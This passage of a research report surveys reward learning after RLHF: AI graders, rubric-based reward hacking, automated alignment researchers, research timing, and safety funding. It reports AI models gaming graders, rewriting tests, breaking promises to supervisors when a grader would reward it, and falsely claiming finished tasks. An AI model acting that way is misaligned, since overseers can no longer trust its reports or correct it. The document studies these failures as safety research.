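One argument on an alignment forum was that RLHF with human labels might soon be obsolete. Another chatbot would choose between the policy's latest answers, and a method such as DPO would train the policy on those choices without a reward model. On this view, even having weak evaluators supervise strong policies might not be much of a problem, because a weaker model could get a stronger one started, and the stronger model could then follow written labelling instructions to train an equally strong successor. People would contribute only the instructions and perhaps some spot checks.

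Much of what was predicted has happened. Olmo's preference pairs come from models, and DeepSeek's policy grades itself against written criteria with few human labels. Two parts of the argument have held up less well. StepFun and others still use reward models, though in a form that reasons, and human comparisons still help to train judges and rubric writers. People do as little labelling as predicted, but that small amount has remained more useful than expected.

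Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how small the human contribution is. DeepSeek gives no number for its "minimal set", and in StepFun's report, the passage on training its judge calls the preference data "curated" without specifying whether people or models made the choices. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro*, a page for developers who want to run that model, lists the collection and labelling of its training data as undisclosed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish full recipes for their reward data either, so most of the evidence on current practice comes from developers of open models.

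The forum argument also assumes that written instructions are the easy part. If people supply only instructions, anything the instructions leave out becomes an evaluator error, which a policy can exploit like any other.

### Overoptimization with a checklist

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a design much like that of the gold-reward experiments. They trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with the reward coming from one model that graded each answer against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off.

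They also measured what share of the criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy at each stage, according to its grader, the whole panel rejected. In medicine this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, and in science from 63% to 75%. With a stronger grader, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

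A better grader did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Strong judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubrics, but preferred the model from before training when they judged the answers without them. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In reward-model terms, the grader's mistakes correspond to fitting error and the rubrics' omissions to evaluator error.

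Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no stronger judge. They have the policy write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the grader's own score kept rising until the end of training or close to it. Burns and colleagues needed the true labels to find the best moment to stop training, so a signal that doesn't require them would be valuable. However, it can't reveal what the rubric omits, and four runs with small policies are little evidence that it works elsewhere.

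Policies also exploit automatic checks, but in different ways. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits. Under human and AI feedback, policies often exploit surface features such as length or flattery. If a check covers only the final answer, a policy can guess it and then invent the reasoning. A policy may also learn what a particular judge misses or, if it can use a computer, rewrite the tests. Developers now routinely look for reward hacking. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes an audit of passing runs to check whether the model had solved the task or gamed the evaluation.

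### Policies that act on what the grader wants

An audit can find cheating that has already happened, but it can't show whether a policy behaves well because developers want it to or because it expects a grader to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides a way to distinguish these two motives.

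The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts from a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If both copies then wrote code in the style they believed the grader rewarded, the model was favoring the grader over users. The researchers first tried this method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

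They then applied it to four stages of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3, a capabilities-focused run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

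The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were swapped. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

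Earlier work on the same o3 run had found that explicit reasoning about graders increased during training. In the new tests, the early and late versions wrote about the grader at similar rates, in 30 to 32% of cases, so reading a model's reasoning would have missed most of the change. Højmark and colleagues also cite reports from Anthropic that probes like those used on reward models detected signs of grader awareness inside Claude models that had not mentioned grading.

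These results come from unreleased versions of one model, mostly on coding tasks, and cannot show how much of the tendency safety training would remove. They do make it harder to dismiss the gap between reward and result as merely theoretical, and a more accurate reward model would not close that gap. Højmark's method can at least help detect it. The method requires a way to change the model's beliefs and a behaviour that is easy to count, but it does not require anyone who can judge the model's best work.

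### Tasks that nobody can check

These results show what happens when evaluators become cheaper, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when evaluators become less able than the policy. Programs replaced people mainly in mathematics, code and other fields where answers can be verified. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that no such check exists for many tasks that matter, including creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents. DeepSeek's decision to train R1's reasoning without a reward model is therefore little evidence of whether one will be needed to judge a research plan.

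In those other fields, AI graders now do much of the work, but people can still check their grades. Mahmoud and colleagues trusted their panel partly because it agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Once people can't assess the answers, that comparison won't be informative, and a panel whose members share a mistake will look just as reliable as one that is right.

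The record since 2022 could be misleading about superhuman work. Developers dropped reward models first where they had a better alternative, and there may be none for superhuman work, so reward models may be harder to replace than they look. Comparison data may also prove less durable than it has so far, because throughout these years people could still usually tell which of two answers was better.

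## Should this work be done now, or left to companies and later AI researchers?

Training methods have changed so fast since 2022 that a researcher could reasonably prefer to wait until they settle, but waiting has disadvantages too. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main arguments for acting early and for waiting in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He was writing about existential risks, which are threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and he often used AI as an example.

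Ord's case for delay rests on what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends ten years trying to make AI safer may learn afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that a different part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that new tools have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He was looking 25 to 35 years ahead because he cited a survey in which experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers.

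The horizon is much shorter now, but AI changes more in a year than it did then, and the risk of wasted work depends on how much changes before anyone uses it. Reward learning already has examples of such waste. The 2017 team's method for choosing which video clips to compare sometimes did worse than choosing at random, and pretrained models later let researchers get much more from each human judgment without it. Reward models that score single steps of reasoning looked promising for mathematics until DeepSeek gave up on them.

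Ord also saw reasons to start early, including course setting, since a change of direction does more good the sooner it comes. Some reward-learning experiments can change the direction of research, though refining a method that already works rarely does. The overoptimization curves showed developers the danger of training too hard on a learned score. A full sandwiching experiment, in which experts check a policy that non-experts have trained with AI help, could show whether a large share of present work is heading in the right direction.

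Self-improvement, in Ord's sense, covers skills, training and better-run organisations. For example, people who have watched a policy exploit a reward model learn what to look for next time. However, Ord counts only improvements that last with little upkeep. A sense of what counts as good evidence should last longer than familiarity with one training recipe, which quickly becomes outdated.

Growth means using work now to obtain more work later. Ord guessed that an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could yield a hundred hours of later work, and he granted that early research might help by making a subject academically respectable. RLHF made learning from human judgments respectable after most machine-learning researchers had dismissed it as impractical. But that growth has already happened, and another paper on reward models will attract few additional people.

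Ord was least sure of serial depth, which matters when each step has to wait for the one before. The business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most. Recursive reward modeling is serial by design, because each agent helps people judge the next.

Ord recommended leaving most direct research for later decades and thought early research was worthwhile mainly for its effects on direction, skills and growth. He did not have to consider that most of the later researchers might be AI systems.

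### If AI researchers do a hundred times as much

Some AI strategy researchers, who study how society should handle advanced AI, now propose postponing every question that can wait until AI has multiplied their research capacity a hundredfold. They guess this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. They think many questions can wait in areas including the alignment of superintelligent AI, but they would still do a quick first pass on each in case AI's help does not arrive.

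A reply to this proposal puts the disagreement into numbers. Suppose each doubling of the total work on a topic adds the same amount of value. The value of one more hour is then inversely proportional to the total, so if AI researchers later do 100 times as much work, an hour now is worth only about 1% of what it would otherwise be. If the probability of this is p, an hour now keeps the following share of its value:

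(1 − p) + p/100

| Chance of 100 times as much work later | Share of value that work now keeps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 2.0% |

A 50% chance that AI labour becomes abundant therefore cuts the value of work done now by about half. That is rarely enough to rule out a project, because the best project in one area is often more than twice as valuable as the best in another. On the same assumptions, if a topic has a 50% chance of becoming redundant, a field should put half as much total effort into it as into an equally important topic that won't become redundant. If the chance is 90%, the field should put in a tenth as much.

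The reply's author found it hard to be more than 90% sure of such help on any given topic. A company whose AI suddenly improves might not use it for this work, and outsiders might have no access to it. People might need the answers sooner than expected. AI could also become excellent at engineering long before it became good at conceptual questions. One of the proposal's defenders thought that higher confidence was sometimes justified, because a large enough burst of progress makes many hard tasks trivial. By this reasoning, people before the industrial revolution could safely have predicted that the world would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

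He also pointed out that work done as insurance has to be useful in the futures where AI labour never arrives. This is a serious problem for reward-model research. If AI labour does not arrive before evaluators fall behind, oversight research has probably had to do without it too, and fitting a poor evaluator more closely is worth very little. Work done as insurance should go mostly into building better evaluators or detecting when an evaluator has failed.

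### What early work leaves behind

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that unfinished research keeps its value because people can direct AI researchers to continue it. Without that research, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue. The essay is mainly about theoretical work, including work that would take people decades to make practical on their own.

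Commenters raised several objections to this argument. One estimated that short timelines still make distant theory about ten times less valuable, because time spent on it is taken from more urgent work. The same commenter worried that a flawed idea could lead AI researchers astray, and that people who have spent years on a theory have a motive to believe the argument. Another thought that AI companies would control most of the computing power, so research that their leaders did not respect would never be continued. This last objection doesn't apply to reward modeling, since companies already understand and use it. For the same reason, AI researchers need little more human work on it to start from. They can already read a large literature on reward models, and one more paper adds very little to it.

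*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) makes a related argument about the people who will direct the AI researchers. It contrasts two ways of combining human and AI effort. Suppose AI contributes 100 units of work and human understanding rises from 1 unit to 2. If the contributions add, the total rises only from 101 to 102. If they multiply, because AI output is only as useful as people's ability to direct and judge it, the total doubles from 100 to 200. The essay suggests that on the multiplicative view, understanding built today could be worth ten times as much when AI does most of the research.

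One reply agreed that supervision would limit progress but proposed developing better methods of oversight rather than expertise in particular problems. Expertise prepares a researcher to supervise AI on one problem, while better oversight methods would let people use stronger AI systems safely on every problem. The multiplicative model therefore supports reward-learning research only to the extent that it teaches people to judge AI work or provides a method for doing so.

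Some work is also hard to speed up, however many AI researchers are available. Agents can test a hundred variants of a reward model at once, but if a problem has one central obstacle, the rest of the work has to wait until somebody overcomes it. Collecting human judgments is slow too. Suppose a project takes ten months, eight for programming and analysis and two for collecting careful expert judgments. If AI does the first part a hundred times faster, the project still takes nearly 2.1 months, so it is less than five times faster overall. Researchers who expect to need many human judgments, or studies of how human evaluators behave over time, therefore have more reason to start early than those who need only computers.

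### What AI researchers have done so far

Anthropic has tried handing reward-learning research to AI, so much of this can now be checked against experience. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, announced in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of training a strong model on a weak model's labels, described in an earlier section. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred, as a reward model does. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong model had four billion. Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code with the others.

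The score was again the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, with a maximum of 1. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour.

One of their methods, which scored 0.93, shows how a student can improve on bad labels. The agents first looked inside the student, without using any labels, for a pattern that consistently separated preferred from rejected answers. They gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the weak supervisor, and trained the student on those. Then they made small random changes to the student and favoured those that made its choices more confident and more consistent when the two answers swapped places. For example, if the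 student gave answer A a 90% chance of being better when A came first, it should still give A a 90% chance when B came first. Finally, they combined the predictions of 16 students trained this way.

There are several reasons to discount the 0.97 somewhat. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data also guided their search. They also found several ways to raise scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. The human baseline came from tuning known methods, not from an equally long search for new ones. The team tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming; one worked on both, but the other failed on programming. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers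 suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, and that the agents' ideas exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

In a larger study in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and revealing private information. Four agents surveyed the literature on each behaviour. Then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each idea, an agent wrote a short paper before seeing any results, and another model checked the code against the rules. Training for each idea took about half an hour on one processor. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

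Each failure had three to five public tests. The researchers measured how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed on each test, then scored the method by the geometric mean of those shares, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

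For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and each had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

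Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest between people and agents was uneven. The people could not test an idea and revise it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts and so benefits from luck. The most quotable comparison is on deception, 85% for the agents against 20% for the human ideas, but the 20% is an average of six proposals. Anthropic describes the agents' best method as 20% better than the best human one. The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revision dropped "Reliably" and limited the claim to well-characterized failures.

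The August study's results also fit the claim that published human research shapes what AI researchers do. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an extension of a published technique. For power-seeking, 95% trained on comparisons, mostly with direct preference optimization. When the researchers left out the literature survey in a flattery experiment, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though this was only one run.

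New human ideas made no such difference. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that each began with one of the human proposals as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. In the April study, however, giving each of the nine agents a different, loosely described direction sped up progress and raised the final score, because agents left to themselves soon converged on a few approaches. A list of specific ideas prepared in advance had worked much worse during development. So far, AI researchers seem to benefit from a broad literature and perhaps from being told to spread out, but not from an additional detailed proposal.

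In a further trial, closer to the situation this report is about, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. But the same audit guided the search and measured the result, and the released model's training had many other aims. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

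### Which reward-learning tasks come with a score

Both studies used problems where a computer could score the agents' work. An agent can then try hundreds of ideas, discard the failures and build on the rest without waiting for a person to judge them. Wen and colleagues call such problems outcome-gradable, and argue that the main obstacle in alignment research is now shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good measures of success.

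A good deal of reward-learning research already has a measure of this kind, as the table shows.

| Task | Available score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing overoptimization | Gold reward after training | Errors of the gold evaluator |
| Learning from fewer judgments | Labels needed to reach a given result | Fatigue and misunderstanding in real evaluators |
| Removing known biases | Accuracy on examples that isolate the bias | Biases that nobody has named |
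| Weak-to-strong generalization | Performance gap recovered | Tasks where no correct labels exist |
| Explaining a reward model's scores | Success at predicting the effect of a change | Whether people interpret the explanation correctly |
| Helping people to judge AI work | Agreement with experts | Work that no expert can judge |
| Deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use | None | |

The first four need no people once somebody has prepared the data, so they are the easiest to hand over. They include most of the work on robustness and on reducing the number of labels needed, so the argument for leaving research to AI applies more strongly to that work than to alignment research in general. Explanations can be partly measured. Experiments on human evaluators produce a score, but they remain slow because people have to take part.

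Building the scores is harder to leave for later. Someone has to find tasks with known answers that resemble the tasks that matter, keep some of them hidden, and check that a high score means what it appears to mean. This work matters because the agents found unintended ways to raise their scores. In the August study, agents produced methods that generalised when they worked toward several tests, but not when they worked toward only one. If experts' judgments will serve as the known answers, researchers also have to collect them while experts can still give them.

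### Work that nobody can score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, covers the last row of the table. They warn against a plan that several companies have in mind, in which each generation of AI would do the research needed to align the next, and people would decide from the results whether the next one was safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work.

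Some tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, while others are fuzzy, with no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people consistently misjudge. People training an AI system on such tasks would reward what persuades them, so the remaining mistakes would be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. An AI system may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. It can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

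Even correct results can mislead when combined. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption with a 20% chance of being false, that chance is at least 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect studies by AI agents to share more errors than studies by humans do, partly because agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases.

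In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Alignment offers fewer safe chances to learn this way, because the first sign of an over-optimistic assessment could be a dangerous system already in use. Current models' behavior on crisp tasks is not reassuring either. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time.

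This warning implies that some reward-learning research can't be left to later AI researchers. Developers will train those AI researchers on somebody's judgment of their research. If the judges favour a persuasive mistake, the AI researchers will learn to make it and will carry it into their later work on reward models. People therefore need at least a rough method for rewarding good research on fuzzy questions before they can safely delegate those questions. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction, and chose their ten failures partly because fixed tests, rather than open-ended human judgment, would decide whether a method worked. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make it possible to tackle problems without scores. That depends on the agents' success carrying over from the cases that people can measure.

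### Would companies do the work anyway?

Safety researchers might also leave this work to AI companies, a view that one commenter in an online discussion of RLHF set out without fully endorsing. On this view, companies will train on human feedback because they want systems that do as customers ask, so the few safety researchers should study the ways in which human feedback will prove insufficient. For example, a policy might learn to win approval instead of doing what people want. Someone who replied agreed with this as a general rule, but thought safety researchers might still try things that companies would not. Their example was Redwood Research, a safety group that had tried to reduce a reward model's errors to an extremely low rate.

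Ajeya Cotra made the fuller case in 2021, in the proposal that introduced sandwiching. She expected commercial work to differ from the research she wanted in three ways. Companies can often get better results by just using a larger model, while she wanted researchers to get more out of a model of a given size. Companies would also pick the easiest profitable task and hire the best evaluators they could find, but sandwiching deliberately uses people who know too little. Finally, companies would settle for tricks that work for one product, and safety research needs methods that work across subjects and for much larger models.

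Cotra also thought it mattered who did the work. An engineer who uses human feedback to improve Facebook's news feed has no reason to keep asking whether the method would work on a system more capable than people. Christiano led the 2020 work on summaries out of concern about long-term risk, and Cotra guessed that without him a study as large and careful might have taken another year or so to appear. She also thought that newcomers at first make a field more productive, by providing mentors, colleagues and an audience, and that crowding reduces the value of each additional person only later. In 2021 she placed practical alignment research near that early stage.

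Five years later, her prediction looks largely right. Companies have put great effort into cheaper labels, better graders and rubrics, all of which improve products, but they have not published the full sandwiching experiment she described. Some of the relevant research has still come from companies. OpenAI's safety researchers did the first weak-to-strong experiments, Google DeepMind's trained a policy with debate, and Anthropic's built the automated researchers. Work that makes a task harder than any product requires seems neglected both inside and outside companies.

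### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Work that companies want can also do harm if it makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous systems sooner. Cotra thought this harm was unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Investment in AI was then about a hundred times larger than spending on the kind of research she proposed, so each dollar spent on that research would have to attract about $100 of extra AI investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as the research. This reasoning is hardest to defend for early RLHF, which was used to build ChatGPT.

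Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued about this under Christiano's 2023 retrospective. Christiano had written that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

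Habryka found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. He believed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which he estimated was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI. He said that no other AI capabilities lab, except Anthropic, had set up its own RLHF system between the two releases, and he discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He took this as evidence that RLHF would not have arrived at the same time anyway.

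Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. He thought the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared. He had seen direct comparisons in which a model trained with RLHF was only modestly better than one trained by imitation. He also thought the team that built ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good even without the earlier safety work. Habryka did not accept that as independent evidence, because the team's leader, John Schulman, also cared about safety.

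Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared definitions. Habryka was counting $200 to $500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including large technology companies' internal spending. He estimated that $50 to $125 billion of this depended on how well products did, so ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that share. Christiano said he could probably agree to a 2 to 5% increase in total investment. They still disagreed about what effect the money had.

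| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Importance of RLHF to ChatGPT's success | Modest; imitation of good dialogues would have done about as well | At least half |
| Main reason | Progress was coming anyway | Contingent events set off a race |

Habryka's estimate was higher because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building general AI, and because ChatGPT had started a race between Microsoft and Google. By his figures, RLHF brought powerful AI at least 4 to 8 weeks closer if it was responsible for half of the effect. Christiano also doubted that delay would have been purely beneficial. He argued that if companies had underestimated their models for longer, progress would have been more abrupt when they found out, and that most useful safety research has to wait for systems that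 are close to being dangerous.

Within weeks, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened users, which seemed to offer a test. Another commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka relied on that guess and took the chatbot's behaviour as a sign that imitation was not an adequate commercial substitute for RLHF. Someone replied that poor training was to blame, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained by imitation did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so its behaviour was weak evidence for either view.

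Christiano observed that his and Habryka's figures reflect a general difference in outlook. He thinks that underlying trends decide most of what happens in technology, while Habryka gives more weight to particular people and events. The outlook someone takes affects their estimate of the benefits of early RLHF as well as the harm. If companies were about to adopt it anyway, the early work did little damage, and its main benefit was to let safety researchers start sooner on what came next. Christiano made this claim, although he conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work until models were larger. If nobody else was about to adopt it, the early work achieved more but also did more to speed up AI.

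A modest improvement to reward models in 2026 is unlikely to change AI's pace by close to these amounts, because so many companies are making such improvements. The concern applies more to better evaluators, because a reliable way to judge work that people cannot check would let companies sell AI for tasks where customers do not yet trust it. Christiano expected his preferred follow-up research, which included combining human and AI feedback, to make AI more useful and to face the same objection, but he still tentatively thought it was worth doing.

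## How have funders and laboratories answered?

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in an essay that training on human feedback alone would probably end with AI systems taking control from people. A reader asked her why people who cared about safety worked on RLHF. Cotra said that many of the researchers who had developed the method agreed with her, and she gave three reasons why they had worked on it anyway.

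Human feedback was better than the likely alternative, which was to train AI entirely on automatic rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems, and wait until it was capable enough to also follow instructions. Cotra thought it had been worth moving the culture of AI laboratories away from such easy rewards. She also gave the dependency argument, that human feedback has to work fairly well before anyone can test debate and recursive reward modeling. Finally, human feedback provides a realistic baseline. Researchers can't tell whether a new oversight method is an improvement if they have only compared it with something worse than ordinary practice.

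Cotra defended the earlier work, but she guessed that safety researchers should not spend much more time refining "pure human feedback". She said the practitioners she had talked to largely agreed. When asked what she meant, she named tricks to improve sample efficiency and further projects that use plain RLHF to learn how plain RLHF works. She thought OpenAI's recent work on AI-written critiques was a step in a better direction.

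This was a personal view in a comment thread, not a funding policy, and it concerned where additional research effort should go. The advice on sample efficiency has held up fairly well, since AI labels soon made ordinary comparisons very cheap. The advice against studying plain RLHF seems worse because, read literally, it would have discouraged the overoptimization experiments that Gao and colleagues published later the same year. Other groups have since repeated those experiments with new evaluators and training methods.

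Developers have also gone back to automatic rewards for mathematics and code, which complicates her point about culture. This shift doesn't strengthen the case for more efficient RLHF. DeepSeek dropped learned reward models from its reasoning training because policies exploited them, and a method that needed fewer labels would not have fixed that.

### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has been the largest funder of AI safety research for years. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provide most of its money. Its calls for proposals are better evidence of what it wanted than one employee's comment, but they don't show what it funded.

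In its 2021 request for proposals on aligning deep learning systems, the funder offered up to $1 million per project for up to two years. It listed four ways training on human feedback could go wrong, none of which is an error in fitting a model to that feedback. People might be unable to judge complex behaviour, or an AI system might deliberately deceive them. A system that had received good feedback might still pursue the wrong goal in a new setting, or it might behave well during training only so that developers would release it.

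Applicants could choose among four research directions: measuring risks such as reward hacking, enhancing human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, which described the second direction, Cotra wanted projects that improved on what she called naive human feedback in cases where the model knows more than the people judging it. An example was getting a model to translate accurately into a language its evaluators can't read.

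She suggested training helper models to point out flaws, dividing an evaluation into easier questions, and automatically discarding judgments that were likely to be wrong. A less familiar idea used time as a measure of difficulty. Researchers would train a model on judgments that people had made after one minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then test whether it could predict what they would conclude after five hours. Success would give developers some evidence that a reward model can learn how people's judgments change with more thought, rather than only reproduce the judgments they have already made. The test requires patient evaluators rather than experts, although people who think for five hours can still be wrong.

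The 2021 call did include saving labels, but as a way to compare methods. Cotra was especially interested in how each technique changed the performance achieved with a given amount of human work. Open Philanthropy also recommended $70,000 for MineRL BASALT, a competition in which entrants built AI systems that learned from human feedback inside the video game Minecraft. One of the competition's stated aims was to encourage efficient use of feedback.

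The 2021 call led to $16.6 million in grants, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) by Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Of the 24 named recipients, seven worked on enhancing human feedback, eight on truthful AI, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks, and one was listed as "other". The seven included Samuel Bowman, who led the early sandwiching experiment. Good Ventures does not divide the sum by direction. Equal grants to all recipients would have given the human-feedback group about $4.8 million, but the actual figure could be quite different.

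### Only if the humans are wrong

By 2025 the list had grown to 21 research areas. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It favoured eight areas, including tests of whether AI systems could defeat the people and programs watching them, and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It set a high bar for proposals in three other areas.

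The Open Philanthropy research area closest to reward learning was "reward hacking of human oversight", which the funder neither favoured nor discouraged. The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), required eligible projects to study mistakes made by the human evaluators. The funder did not want projects that "merely demonstrate" that a policy can exploit a learned reward model.

That condition nearly matches the distinction between evaluator error and fitting error. The guide's main example of work to extend was the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people. Applicants could repeat it with larger models and more realistic feedback, or with a model that knows its evaluators' biases. They could also test whether remedies such as debate still work when a policy is trained against them. The gold-reward experiments would not have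 qualified under this heading because they treat the gold evaluator as correct. Ensembles of reward models tested the same way would not have qualified either.

None of the 21 areas was about learning from fewer judgments. Several covered interpretability, but none was specific to reward models. Applicants who wanted to apply interpretability to a practical problem had to compare their methods with the best methods that don't look inside the model, because the funder had seen few cases where interpretability worked better. The model-auditing experiments with an AI investigator later gave some support to that caution.

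Open Philanthropy said that its list favoured areas its grant evaluators knew well and should not be read as a ranking of what mattered most. It did not say that it had come to regard refinements of RLHF as obsolete. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for a research fellowship at the funder, a fellow may write a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance. This usually takes a long review of the literature and many conversations with outside experts. A topic can therefore be missing from a call because nobody had the time or background to write it up.

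Open Philanthropy did explain one related choice. In its section on models that break their developers' rules, it asked for cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal rather than ordinary mistakes, because it expected developers to reduce those mistakes anyway as they made models more capable. A similar argument could apply to sample efficiency, which companies have commercial reasons to improve, but Open Philanthropy did not make it.

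The funder was clearer about RLHF itself, writing that sufficiently capable systems could subvert it by exploiting the reward or deceiving their overseers. It wanted some of its money to go to techniques that would still work on systems far more capable than humans, but it was not confident that any existing technique would.

Open Philanthropy has also supplied $12 million for FAR.AI, a safety research group, to distribute as grants, according to *FAR.AI Grant Program*. One grant supports a project that uses weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman AI, starting with chess and Go, where such systems already exist.

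The sums have since grown a great deal. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimated in summer 2026 that Coefficient Giving had given about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and would give about $1 billion in 2026. It also listed open calls for proposals from the funder. These totals include money for work such as training newcomers to the field, and the digest doesn't divide them by research topic, so they don't show whether reward learning's share has risen or fallen.

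### A government fund that did ask for reward models

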